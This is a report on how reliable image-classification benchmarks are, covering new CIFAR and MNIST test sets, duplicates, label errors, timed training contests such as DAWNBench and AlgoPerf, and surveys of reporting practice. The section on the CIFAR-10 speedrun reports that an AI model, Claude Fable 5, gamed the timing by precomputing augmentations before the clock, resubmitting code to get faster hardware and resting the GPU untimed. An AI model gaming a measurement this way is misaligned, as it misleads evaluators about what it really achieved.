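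A single protocol can also suit some methods better than others. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32, and a loss called FastAP did poorly. When they repeated the bird experiment with batches of 256, FastAP matched the other losses. Jha and colleagues raise the same concern about architecture search, where a network may look good only because it suits the fixed hyperparameters of the final training. They propose training each network with nine different settings and reporting both the average and the best result. Yang and colleagues let every architecture search method keep its own recipe and still found only small gains over random networks, so a shared protocol can't be the main reason the gains are small. Contests with rules set in advance go further and leave the tuning to each method's own developers.

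The hardest objection to answer is that semi-supervised learning, architecture search and metric learning were not picked at random. Musgrave and colleagues set out to check whether metric learning's large claims were true, and a re-run that confirmed every claim would probably be harder to publish. We therefore cannot estimate from these studies what share of published gains in image classification would disappear. Three of the four fields also measure progress against a baseline that researchers rarely care about for its own sake, such as a network trained on 4,000 labels or a random architecture, so the baseline is easy to neglect. Ordinary classification with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels may be less affected, because many groups have tuned the standard ResNets for their own use, but none of these studies measured that.

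## New and repaired test sets for MNIST and CIFAR

Researchers can check published results without re-training the networks by changing the test images. Because researchers have spent years choosing methods by their scores on the same 10,000 test images for each dataset, the published accuracies may be too high, and the ranking of methods may not hold for other images. Several groups have checked this by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and MNIST or by repairing the old test sets.

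### A second test set for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 draws its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures found by entering about 75,000 keywords into search engines. In 2018 Recht and colleagues repeated the selection from that collection. They found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. The exact mix matters because some keywords are unexpected, such as "stealth bomber", the most common one for airplanes.

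To build CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10, one team member took the role of the students who had labelled the original images and picked about 9,000 candidates, following the original instructions. Another, in the role of the researchers who had checked the students' work, removed unclear images. The team then drew about 2,000 images with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10 and removed near-copies of images in the old dataset. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

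They tested 30 models in 2018 and 34 in a follow-up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* The code came from public repositories. They used ready-trained networks where they could and otherwise ran the published training commands. The table shows eight of the 34:

| Model | Old test set (%) | New test set (%) | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
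|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |
| ShakeDrop | 96.9 | 92.3 | 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 7.1 | 12 | 16 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |

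Every model did worse on the new images. The 2018 paper put the drop at 4 to 10 points for a broad range of deep networks, and the full range in 2019 was 3 to 15. A straight line describes the relation between the two accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76, so a gain of one point on the old test set corresponds to about 1.7 points on the new one.

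### Overfitting or harder images

Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts. Let S be the old test set, D the whole population of images it represents, S′ and D′ the same for the new set, and L a model's error rate. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of overfitting to the old test images, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling error. With 2,000 images, sampling error is about 1.2 points either way, which is too little to explain the drop.

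The best network's lead over ResNet-110 grew from 4.9 points on the original images to 10.3 on the new ones. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, this lead should have shrunk, and the slope of the line would be below 1. Recent models would have been affected most, because they build on many rounds of earlier tuning against the original images.

This argument does not rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Another experiment in the same paper makes that unlikely for three of the networks. The team held out a fifth of the original training images, trained the networks on the rest plus the official test images, and repeated this for each fifth. VGG scored 93.5 to 94.0% on the held-out images and 93.6% on the official test set. The corresponding scores were 96.0 to 96.5% and 95.7% for a Wide ResNet, and 97.2 to 97.4% and 97.1% for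 Shake-Shake with Cutout. Researchers had not been ranking networks on the held-out images, so the similar scores suggest that years of tuning on the official test set inflated these three results very little.

That leaves harder images as the most likely cause, but nobody has found what makes them harder. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each set that were hardest for the models, and their accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new images. A network trained to tell the two test sets apart was right at most 53.1% of the time. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's accuracy on the remaining new images from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one attempt and 85.4% in another.

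Recht and colleagues suspect that small differences in how people selected the images affected accuracy. They built three new ImageNet test sets that differed in how often crowd workers had matched each image to its class, and average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points between them. An accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10 therefore depends partly on how people chose the test images, and two accuracies are comparable only if they were measured on the same images.

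### Small gaps in a stable ranking

None of the 34 models moved more than four places in the ranking on the new images. The models form 561 pairs, and 25 of these changed order. Nineteen of those 25 were among the 59 pairs within 0.4 points of each other on the old test set, and no pair more than 0.8 points apart changed order. A lead of two points on the old test set thus reliably predicted the order on the new one, but a lead of 0.2 points did so only somewhat better than chance.

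Five of the networks scored between 96.9% and 97.1% on the old test set and between 91.4% and 93.0% on CIFAR-10.1, where ShakeDrop moved from last of the five to second. CIFAR-10.1 is too small to show which order is right. At 92% accuracy, a score on its 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.6 points, while a 0.3-point gap on the old set corresponds to a gap of only about 0.5 points on the new one, according to the fitted line.

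A small accuracy gap between two models on an old test set can also be larger on a new one. Recht and colleagues found that adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old images and by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

The stable ranking also doesn't show that the methods themselves explain the differences. The experiment tested the same trained networks on both sets, so a network with a better training recipe kept its advantage. For example, two Wide ResNets scored 95.9% and 95.0% on the old test set. The 2019 paper labels both as size 28-10, so the gap probably comes from the code and the training recipe. The gap was 1.2 points on the new images, so a new test set does not correct for a weak baseline.

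### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner comparison because its creators prepared 60,000 test digits and released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt them from the original scans. The published description of how MNIST was made left out many details, such as how to crop the digits. Yadav and Bottou wrote a first version, matched its training digits to those in MNIST, used the worst matches to correct their code, and repeated these steps. In the final version, 0.25% of the training digits are still one pixel out of place.

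To check the reconstruction, they trained a LeNet-5 on MNIST. It misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the rebuilt copies of the same digits, so the copies are faithful. On the 50,000 recovered digits the error rate was 1.08%. Other classifiers trained on MNIST also did worse on the recovered digits:

| Classifier | Errors on the official 10,000 (%) | Errors on the recovered 50,000 (%) |
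|---|---|---|
| K-nearest-neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The ranking was almost the same on both sets, with the ensemble first each time. The higher error rates could come from 25 years of tuning on the official digits, or those digits could happen to be slightly easy. K-nearest-neighbours has very little to tune, and its error still rose, which would fit the second explanation. But the rise is small enough to be chance.

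VGG-11 made four fewer errors than ResNet-18 on the official test digits, but ResNet-18's error rate was 0.02 percentage points lower on the recovered ones, a difference of about ten digits in 50,000. Each network's error rate on the larger set still has a margin of error of ±0.06 points, so even five times as many test digits can't separate two good MNIST networks that differ by a few errors.

Yadav and Bottou explain why repeated use of a test set makes rankings less unreliable than accuracies. Suppose classifier A makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and classifier B makes 170, where 40 digits are missed only by A and 10 only by B. To allow for repeated use, a researcher can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons made on the same digits. The conclusion that B is better then holds for up to 4,545 comparisons. After only 50 experiments, however, the estimate of A's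 own error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, a range that includes B's 1.7%. The comparison is more reliable because, as in McNemar's test, it depends only on the digits where the classifiers disagree.

The reconstruction also uncovered a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the official test set. Preparing digits from the original scans more carefully than MNIST's creators did can therefore lower a method's accuracy.

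### Duplicate images in CIFAR

Some CIFAR test images have near-copies in the training set, which a network can label correctly from memory. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) used a small trained network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person went through the pairs, starting with the closest, until 20 in a row were clearly different. The paper reported duplicates for 3.25% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, including some copies within the test set. Most duplicates showed the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale.

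A ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a copy in the training set, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicated images and 26.1% on the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, called the result ciFAIR, and tested six networks on it. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks did not change on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet changed places, but their original error rates differed by only 0.01 points, or one image.

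Choosing replacements by hand also seems to have produced images that are harder than average, as with CIFAR-10.1. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 made 51 more errors after the team replaced at most 325 images, so it got at least 16% of the new ones wrong. Replacements of ordinary difficulty would have raised its error rate by about 0.2 points instead of 0.5.

The number of duplicates depends on how strictly one defines them. Recht and colleagues counted about 800 in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8%, and calculated that removing them would lower a 93% accuracy to about 92.4%. Whitton (2025) found in *Watertight Data Splits*, a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that ciFAIR-10 still contained duplicates, 68% more than the 286 test images that Barz and Denzler had matched to training images. ciFAIR-100 had about 4% more. The poster announces another repaired version but gives no accuracies for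 it.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) found the same problem, overlap between training and test images, in all seven image datasets it checked, which did not include CIFAR. The repaired CIFAR sets have had little use as a public benchmark. Anyone can add a network to the leaderboard on the ciFAIR project page, but it lists only the six from the original paper.

### Wrong labels near the ceiling

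Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten test sets. They trained a network on each dataset and flagged images for which it confidently predicted a different label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged image, and the team counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

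| Test set (10,000 images each) | Flagged images | Wrong labels | Share of test set (%) | Images with an agreed new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85 | 318 |

These counts are lower bounds, since nobody checked the images that the network did not flag. However, many of the labels counted as wrong belong to ambiguous pictures. For 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, no answer got a majority of the workers' votes.

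The few wrong labels don't affect a comparison between 93% and 96%. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing them left the rankings unchanged on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the best models now make about as many errors as there are doubtful labels. The ensemble in the MNIST table made 24 errors on the official test digits, and MNIST has at least 15 doubtful labels. The top entry in the archived CIFAR-10 ranking, at 99.5%, made about 50 errors, and CIFAR-10 has at least 54 such labels.

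Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, uses a larger set of human judgements, with about 50 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. For about 80 images (0.8%), most people chose a different class from the official label. A classifier that agreed with the majority on every image would therefore score only 99.2%, and a network that scores 99.5% must match the official label on at least about 30 images where most people chose another class. Some of those labels may be right, because the original labellers knew the search term behind each picture and the voters may not have. Where the labels are wrong, the network has either learned the labellers' habits or matched them by chance.

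Northcutt and colleagues found evidence on ImageNet that stronger networks learn such habits. On the images with corrected labels, NASNet matched the original wrong label 19.6% of the time and ResNet-18 only 6.5%. ResNet-18 predicted the corrected label 82.4% of the time and NASNet 66.3%, which moved NASNet from first to 29th of 34 models. They report the same pattern for 13 CIFAR-10 networks, but this is weak evidence because it rests on the 18 images with an agreed new label.

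Wrong labels also make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all the images. On CIFAR-10, the images that nearly every network missed were even more likely to be mislabelled than expected from Guo's ImageNet results. A gain from 99.3% to 99.5% on CIFAR-10 is 20 images, and without looking at them a reader can't tell whether the new network recognises more objects or reproduces more labelling mistakes.

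## Contests that fix the target, the hardware and the rules

Even with better test images, a method may score higher only because it was trained for longer or tuned better. A contest can instead fix the accuracy and measure how long each method takes to reach it. That time is meaningful only for stated hardware and rules, and contests differ in how much they fix.

### DAWNBench

Stanford University ran DAWNBench from November 2017 to 2020, measuring the time to reach a fixed accuracy. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017) explains this choice with the example of batch size. Larger batches let a GPU process more images per second, but very large ones can leave the network less accurate. The time to reach a fixed accuracy reflects both effects.

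The CIFAR-10 target was 94% accuracy. Entrants chose their own network, training recipe and hardware, and competed on time and cost. Howard (2018) reported in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that entries from fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, won both CIFAR-10 training prizes. The cheapest run cost 26 cents.

When a contest fixes an accuracy target, entrants may be tempted to submit a lucky run. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) re-ran the top entries to check for this, and nearly all the runs reached the target. Those that missed it were mainly from Wide ResNet entries on CIFAR-10 whose learning rate rose and fell in cycles.

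DAWNBench later asked for 50 runs of a CIFAR-10 entry and required at least half of them to reach 94%. The 50 runs that Picard cites came from one such entry. They ranged from 93.7% to 94.5%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. With that spread, a recipe averaging 93.7% would reach 94% about once in twenty runs. Under a single-run rule, that recipe could qualify after enough attempts, but the 50-run rule excludes it.

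The organisers also found that entrants can optimise for a low accuracy target in ways that stop the network from ever reaching a higher one, so they advise setting the target high. To check whether fast ImageNet entries had sacrificed accuracy on new images, they tested them on about 2,800 photographs from Flickr. The entries did about as well as a standard pretrained ResNet-50.

Setting up the contest exposed problems that also affect ordinary papers. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* describes ResNet code in popular libraries that differed in small, unlabelled ways, such as the order of layers within a block or the activation function. One library's high-performance ResNet had a bug that left its accuracy 5% below the original's. The organisers also could not get Adam close to the accuracy of SGD with momentum, the kind of result that Choi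 and colleagues later traced to limited tuning.

Published speed-ups did not multiply either. Stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, should make a ResNet-110 train about 1.25 times faster, and four GPUs should make it train four times faster, so the two together should make it five times faster. The combination reached the target only 1.62 times faster. When the organisers also enlarged the batches to use the extra GPUs fully, the network never reached the target.

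### Seconds to 94% on one GPU

DAWNBench's final CIFAR-10 winner reached 94% accuracy in 10 seconds on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. Jordan converts this to about 32 seconds on one A100, a newer GPU. The recipe it was based on took 26 seconds on a single V100, or about 10.4 on an A100. The winner therefore finished sooner but used about three times as much GPU time. The conversion is uncertain, since the code repository Jordan (2024), *CIFAR-10 Airbench*, lists the older recipe at 8 A100-seconds or more.

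Jordan's contest rules require a single A100. The clock starts when the program first gets the training data and stops when it has produced its test predictions. The mean accuracy over repeated runs must be at least 94%. Entrants may average predictions over altered copies of each test image and warm up the GPU on dummy data before the clock starts.

Under these rules, Jordan's 2024 recipes reached 94% in 3.29 seconds, 95% in 10.4 and 96% in 46.3. The 94% recipe averaged 94.01% over 1,000 runs, and the 95% recipe averaged 95.01% over 200. The repository records 200 runs of a later 96% version, which averaged 96.03% in 34.7 seconds. The original 96% recipe took 14 times as long as the 94% recipe and needed a larger network, more epochs and Cutout, so a method's speed at one target is a poor guide to its speed at another.

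The number of runs matters because the recipes' mean accuracy is only just above the target. Accuracy varies between runs of the 94% recipe with a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, so almost half of the runs fall below 94%. With 1,000 runs, the mean has a standard error of 0.004 points, so a measured mean of 94.01% clearly passes. With 200 runs, the standard error is about 0.009 points, and the same mean could come from a recipe whose true mean is slightly under 94%.

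Jordan built the 94% recipe in steps and measured how long each version took to reach the target:

| Change, added to all those above it | Epochs to 94% | Seconds on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 45 | 18.3 |
| First layer computed from the training images instead of learned | 21 | 8.0 |
| Other layers start by passing their input through | 18 | 6.8 |
| Higher learning rate for some of the weights | 13.5 | 5.1 |
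| Averaging the weights during training (Lookahead) | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Predictions averaged over six copies of each test image instead of two | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating instead of random mirroring | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compiled code | 9.9 | 3.29 |

Time-to-target puts very different changes on one scale. For example, the small accuracy gain from alternating mirroring is equivalent to saving about 9% of the training time. Compiling the code saves 14% without changing the accuracy, but the measured time excludes compilation, which takes up to several minutes.

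Two papers could measure the same change correctly and report quite different speed-ups, because the percentage depends on the rest of the training recipe. Initializing the later layers to pass their input through almost unchanged cut the epochs from 21 to 18, a reduction of 14%. When Jordan removed the same feature from the finished recipe, the epochs rose from 9.9 to 12.8, so the feature had reduced them by 23%. It removed about three epochs in both cases.

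### The current record and disputes over the clock

Jordan later replaced most of the SGD updates with Muon and cut the time to 2.59 seconds, with a mean accuracy of 94.01% over 200 runs. Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds. insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025) describes Hiverge as a start-up that uses AI to discover algorithms.

In July 2026 the record stood at 1.828 seconds, measured over 200 runs. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (Fulcrum, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 set it. Fable started from Hiverge's code and trained first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, and finally at full size. The early steps needed much less compute, though the schedule was slightly longer, and the gain was 7.6%.

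Fable also found ways to lower the measured time without faster training. It prepared all the augmented images before the clock started, which would have brought the time to 1.766 seconds. It resubmitted identical code to try to get a faster machine, which could bring the time to 1.726 seconds. It also let the GPU rest for 60 untimed seconds before each run, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Fulcrum removed these gains from the reported record.

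The timing method can matter as much as the improvement. During the search, Fulcrum's timing program measured Hiverge's recipe at 2.16 seconds, 9% above the published 1.98. That difference is larger than Fable's gain, so Fulcrum timed both recipes again with a program that matched the published figures. Comparing Fable's new time with the 2.16 seconds from the first program would overstate the gain.

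These records show how fast a complete training recipe can be, but they cannot rank optimisers, because entrants may change the network, the data processing and the optimiser together. Kasimbeg and colleagues criticise the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest for small language models, for the same reason. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, adds that the NanoGPT records include only the ideas that worked. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records, but nobody knows how many changes they tried and dropped.

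The 96% recipe does not seem to be specific to CIFAR-10. Jordan ran it on CIFAR-100 without new tuning and got 79.27%, against 77.54% for the best published ResNet-18 figure, both without Cutout. Part of the 1.7-point lead again comes from averaging over copies of the test images.

### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf, the contest that Dahl and colleagues proposed in 2023, fixes the network as well as the hardware, so that only the training algorithm can differ. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports AlgoPerf's first competition, which had eight tasks: two in image classification on ImageNet, two in speech recognition, and one each in translation, MRI reconstruction, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting molecular properties. Each task had a fixed dataset, network, loss, target and time limit.

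Entrants can supply only four pieces of code. One updates the weights, one sets up the optimiser's internal state (including any learning-rate schedule), one chooses how to build batches from the training data, and one sets the batch size for each task. The batch size is the only setting entrants may choose separately for each task. The 2026 version adds a fifth piece, which prepares the weights for evaluation, for instance by switching to an average of past weights.

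The contest has two sets of rules for hyperparameters:

- **External tuning:** The entrant supplies one search space for all tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it, train with each, and keep the time of the fastest run that reaches the target. They repeat this five times with different seeds and take the median.
- **Self-tuning:** The entrant supplies one configuration for all tasks, or code that tunes itself during training, with the tuning time on the clock. In 2025 these entries had three times the time limit of the external entries, and in 2026 they had 1.5 times.

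Each entry thus includes its tuning budget and search space, which papers often leave out. In 2025 the organisers also ran altered versions of some tasks, for example with a different activation function. An entry that failed an altered task lost its score on the original, which discouraged entrants from fitting their methods to the known tasks.

Such a contest is expensive. Scoring all the 2025 entries took 4,270 runs and about 49,000 hours on machines with eight V100 GPUs each.

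### How a performance profile becomes a score

AlgoPerf combines results across tasks using performance profiles. For each task, the organisers divide an entrant's time to reach the target by the fastest entrant's time. The profile is a curve that shows, for each factor τ from 1 to 4, the share of tasks on which this ratio is at most τ. The score is the area under the curve, scaled so that an entrant who is fastest on every task gets 1.

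This is the same as averaging (4 − r)/3 over the tasks. A task counts as zero if the entrant missed the target or took more than four times as long as the fastest entrant.

Suppose A and B compete on two tasks, and C joins later:

| Entrant | Task 1 (hours) | Task 2 (hours) | Score when only A and B compete | Score when all three compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 28 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
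| C | Target missed | 10 | – | 0.50 |

With only A and B, B's ratio on the first task is 15/10 = 1.5, which gives it (4 − 1.5)/3 = 0.83 points. B gets 1 point on the second task, so its score is 0.92, slightly behind A. When C joins, its 10 hours become the fastest time on the second task. Both ratios there double, A's from 1.4 to 2.8 and B's from 1 to 2, so A loses more points. B now leads A, although their times are the same as before and C finishes last.

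AlgoPerf scores from different years cannot be compared, even when the tasks are the same. Scores obtained under its two sets of tuning rules cannot be compared with each other either.

### The 2025 competition

Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, which works on whole weight matrices as Muon does, won under external tuning. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum). Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was the only entry in that category to beat the baseline, by about 8%. It replaces the planned decrease in the learning rate with an average over past weights, so the user need not choose the run length in advance.

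The winning entries stood out more for consistency than for speed. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry reached the target on every task.

The ResNet-50 task on ImageNet caused the most trouble, although ResNet-50 is among the most studied networks in the field. Only one entry, Generalized Adam, reached the target in at least three of the five repetitions. Distributed Shampoo, the baseline and one other entry reached it at least once and fell just short the other times. An entry that narrowly misses the target scores zero, as does one that learns nothing. The organisers set the target the same way as for the other tasks, but Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search space used to set it suited this network unusually well.

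Measuring the average speed-up instead would be more lenient, because it counts a missed target as one reached at the time limit. CASPR Adaptive came third by that measure, although it had a valid time on only four of the eight tasks.

### Thirteen self-tuning entries in 2026

The 2026 results come from a newer version of the contest, which uses four A100 GPUs and adds a ninth task, training a language model. All 13 entries competed under the self-tuning rules. Kasimbeg and colleagues also rescored them with every target made 10% easier. For ResNet-50, this raised the permitted error rate from 22.6% to 24.8%.

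| Entry | Library | Targets reached (of 9) | Score | Rank | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | PyTorch | 6 | 0.568 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | PyTorch | 6 | 0.519 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | PyTorch | 5 | 0.467 | 3 | 5 |
| NAdamW, baseline of the first contest | JAX | 5 | 0.451 | 4 | 8 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | JAX | 5 | 0.441 | 5 | 1 |
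| Muon | PyTorch | 4 | 0.423 | 6 | 4 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | JAX | 5 | 0.411 | 7 | 6 |
| NAdamW | JAX | 4 | 0.384 | 8 | 12 |
| Cautious NAdamW | JAX | 4 | 0.314 | 9 | 11 |
| Muon | JAX | 3 | 0.285 | 10 | 9 |
| Lion | PyTorch | 4 | 0.278 | 11 | 10 |
| AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 3 | 0.246 | 12 | 2 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | JAX | 2 | 0.130 | 13 | 13 |

Schedule-Free AdamW kept its title. Second place went to the AdEMAMix entry that, as described earlier, had collapsed into AdamW.

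With targets 10% easier, that entry fell to seventh, while the AdEMAMix entry that worked as intended rose from twelfth to second. The PyTorch version of Muon rose from sixth to fourth, and it came first with targets 12% easier. Muon gets close to many targets quickly but often fails to reach them.

Relaxing every target by the same percentage makes some tasks much easier than others. With targets 10% easier, the NAdamW baseline reached the click-prediction target in about 5% of its original time, but still needed about 75% for language modelling. The ranking under relaxed targets therefore depends partly on where each target lay on the task's learning curve. Schedule-Free AdamW version 2 in PyTorch stayed near the top at every level of relaxation, which is stronger evidence for it than first place at one level.

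No entry reached the original ResNet-50 target, so that task did not affect the ranking. Six entries, all written in JAX, reached the easier target. A timed contest also measures the software, which can affect whether a method reaches a target in time.

To find out why the two Muon entries scored so differently, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Library | Matrix calculations | Hyperparameters from | Score | Change from the row above |
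|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Repeated on every GPU | JAX entry | 0.285 | – |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | JAX entry | 0.297 | +0.012 |
| PyTorch | Divided among the GPUs | JAX entry | 0.314 | +0.017 |
| PyTorch | Divided among the GPUs | PyTorch entry | 0.423 | +0.109 |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | PyTorch entry | 0.383 | −0.040 |

Changing the hyperparameters moved the score by 0.109, about nine times as much as changing the library. Dividing the matrix calculations among the GPUs moved it by 0.040 with the better hyperparameters and 0.017 with the worse ones, probably because a faster step helps most when the settings are good enough to reach the target.

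The library mattered more for Schedule-Free AdamW version 2 than in the Muon experiment. The method scored 0.568 in PyTorch and 0.441 in JAX, and the two implementations reached different sets of targets. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in running time between the libraries.

Counting updates instead of seconds leaves out how long each update takes. When Kasimbeg and colleagues did this, no entry moved by more than one place in the ranking, though an entry that ran out of time still counted as a failure.

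### One setting for all tasks or a setting for each

Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target, and extrapolated that time for runs that did not reach it.

| Optimiser | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
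| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is clearly the fastest when it is tuned for each task, and NAdamW is slightly ahead when one setting is used for all nine. Researchers working on a single dataset normally tune for it, so their results would be closer to the right-hand column. The self-tuning leaderboard corresponds to the left-hand column, so Muon can rank low there and still win in a paper where it was carefully tuned.

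The share of settings that failed in each method's search partly reflects how well the team already knew which values would work. Only 1% of DiLoCo's settings scored 0.2 or less, against 70% of NAdamW's, which made DiLoCo look the easiest to tune. But DiLoCo's search covered learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.001, while NAdamW's ran from 0.00001 to 0.005, and a search over a narrow range of sensible values naturally produces few failures.

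### What carries over to CIFAR

AlgoPerf has no MNIST or CIFAR task. The PyTorch version of Muon was the fastest entry at predicting molecular properties and clicks, but it missed the MRI target with the same hyperparameters. An optimiser's ranking can change this much between AlgoPerf's own tasks, so its overall score is an unsafe guide to how it would rank on MNIST or a small CIFAR network.

The CIFAR-10 speed records use the images this report covers, but their rules leave the network and the tuning effort open. A researcher could control both by fixing a ResNet-18 and a target on CIFAR-10 and giving every optimiser five trials from a declared search space, repeated five times, for a total of 25 runs per optimiser. A standard ResNet-18 run takes seven minutes on an A100, according to Jordan's repository, so scoring one optimiser would take about three hours. An external-tuning entry in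 AlgoPerf takes about 3,500 hours on an eight-GPU machine.

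## Surveys of what papers disclose, and the reporting rules that followed

Conferences and journals long let authors decide whether to report details such as search spaces and batch sizes, whereas contest organisers can reject entries that omit them. Several groups have measured how much authors disclosed, and findings like theirs prompted the checklists and other rules that some conferences now use.

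### What researchers expect and what they do

Pham and colleagues found that the accuracy of runs with every seed fixed can still differ by up to 2.9 percentage points. They then asked 901 researchers and practitioners with deep-learning experience whether they knew of such differences, and 83.8% were either unaware (63.4%) or unsure (20.4%). More than half (53.7%) were unaware or unsure of any variation between otherwise identical runs, even when the seeds change. People with more experience were no better informed. Only 10.4% expected the accuracy of fixed-seed runs to differ by two points or more. Most (84.5%) expected the training times of such runs to differ by 10% or less, but in the experiments a ResNet-56 took between 2,986 and 7,324 seconds to converge.

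The same team randomly sampled 454 papers from 11 leading conferences in AI, software engineering and computer systems. Of these, 225 trained and evaluated a deep-learning system, and 19.5% of those (about 44 papers, with a margin of 3 percentage points) used several identical training runs to measure how much their results varied. Identical runs use the same data, algorithm and network, but the seed may change. The other papers may have trained many networks with different settings, but they did not repeat one setting to measure the variation. The share among image-classification papers could be higher or lower, because the survey combined three fields.

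Authors describe their own practice more favourably. In 2020 Bouthillier and Varoquaux surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* reports response rates of 35.6% and 48.6% respectively. Respondents typically reported four results per model and task to show the variance, and about half used a different seed for each experiment. They typically had about four baselines, and most said they had tuned them.

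These answers may be too favourable, because more than half of the authors did not reply, and those with careful habits may have been more likely to do so. Even four runs are few. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, a t-test on four runs of each method requires a gap of about 0.35 points for significance at the 5% level.

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* reports that 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers in the survey tuned their hyperparameters, but only 7% and 6% used anything other than manual tuning, grid search or random search. Varoquaux adds that almost half of those who tuned did so by hand, and that authors typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. A full grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters takes 81 runs.

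A more recent survey, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), examined studies that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The most common number of repetitions was one, in 26 studies, and six studies used 100. Only 32 of the 83 studies with some repetition reported the spread of their results. Defect predictors are usually small models, so limited computing power is unlikely to be the main reason for so few repetitions.

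These percentages do not apply to image classification, but the habits behind them are probably common there too. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluation in machine learning and found the same failures in computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and reinforcement learning. Two recurring failures are tuning baselines less carefully than the new method and omitting details of the code from the paper. In one reinforcement learning case, the best of three implementations of the same algorithm scored nearly 2,000 on a standard task, while others scored about 500.

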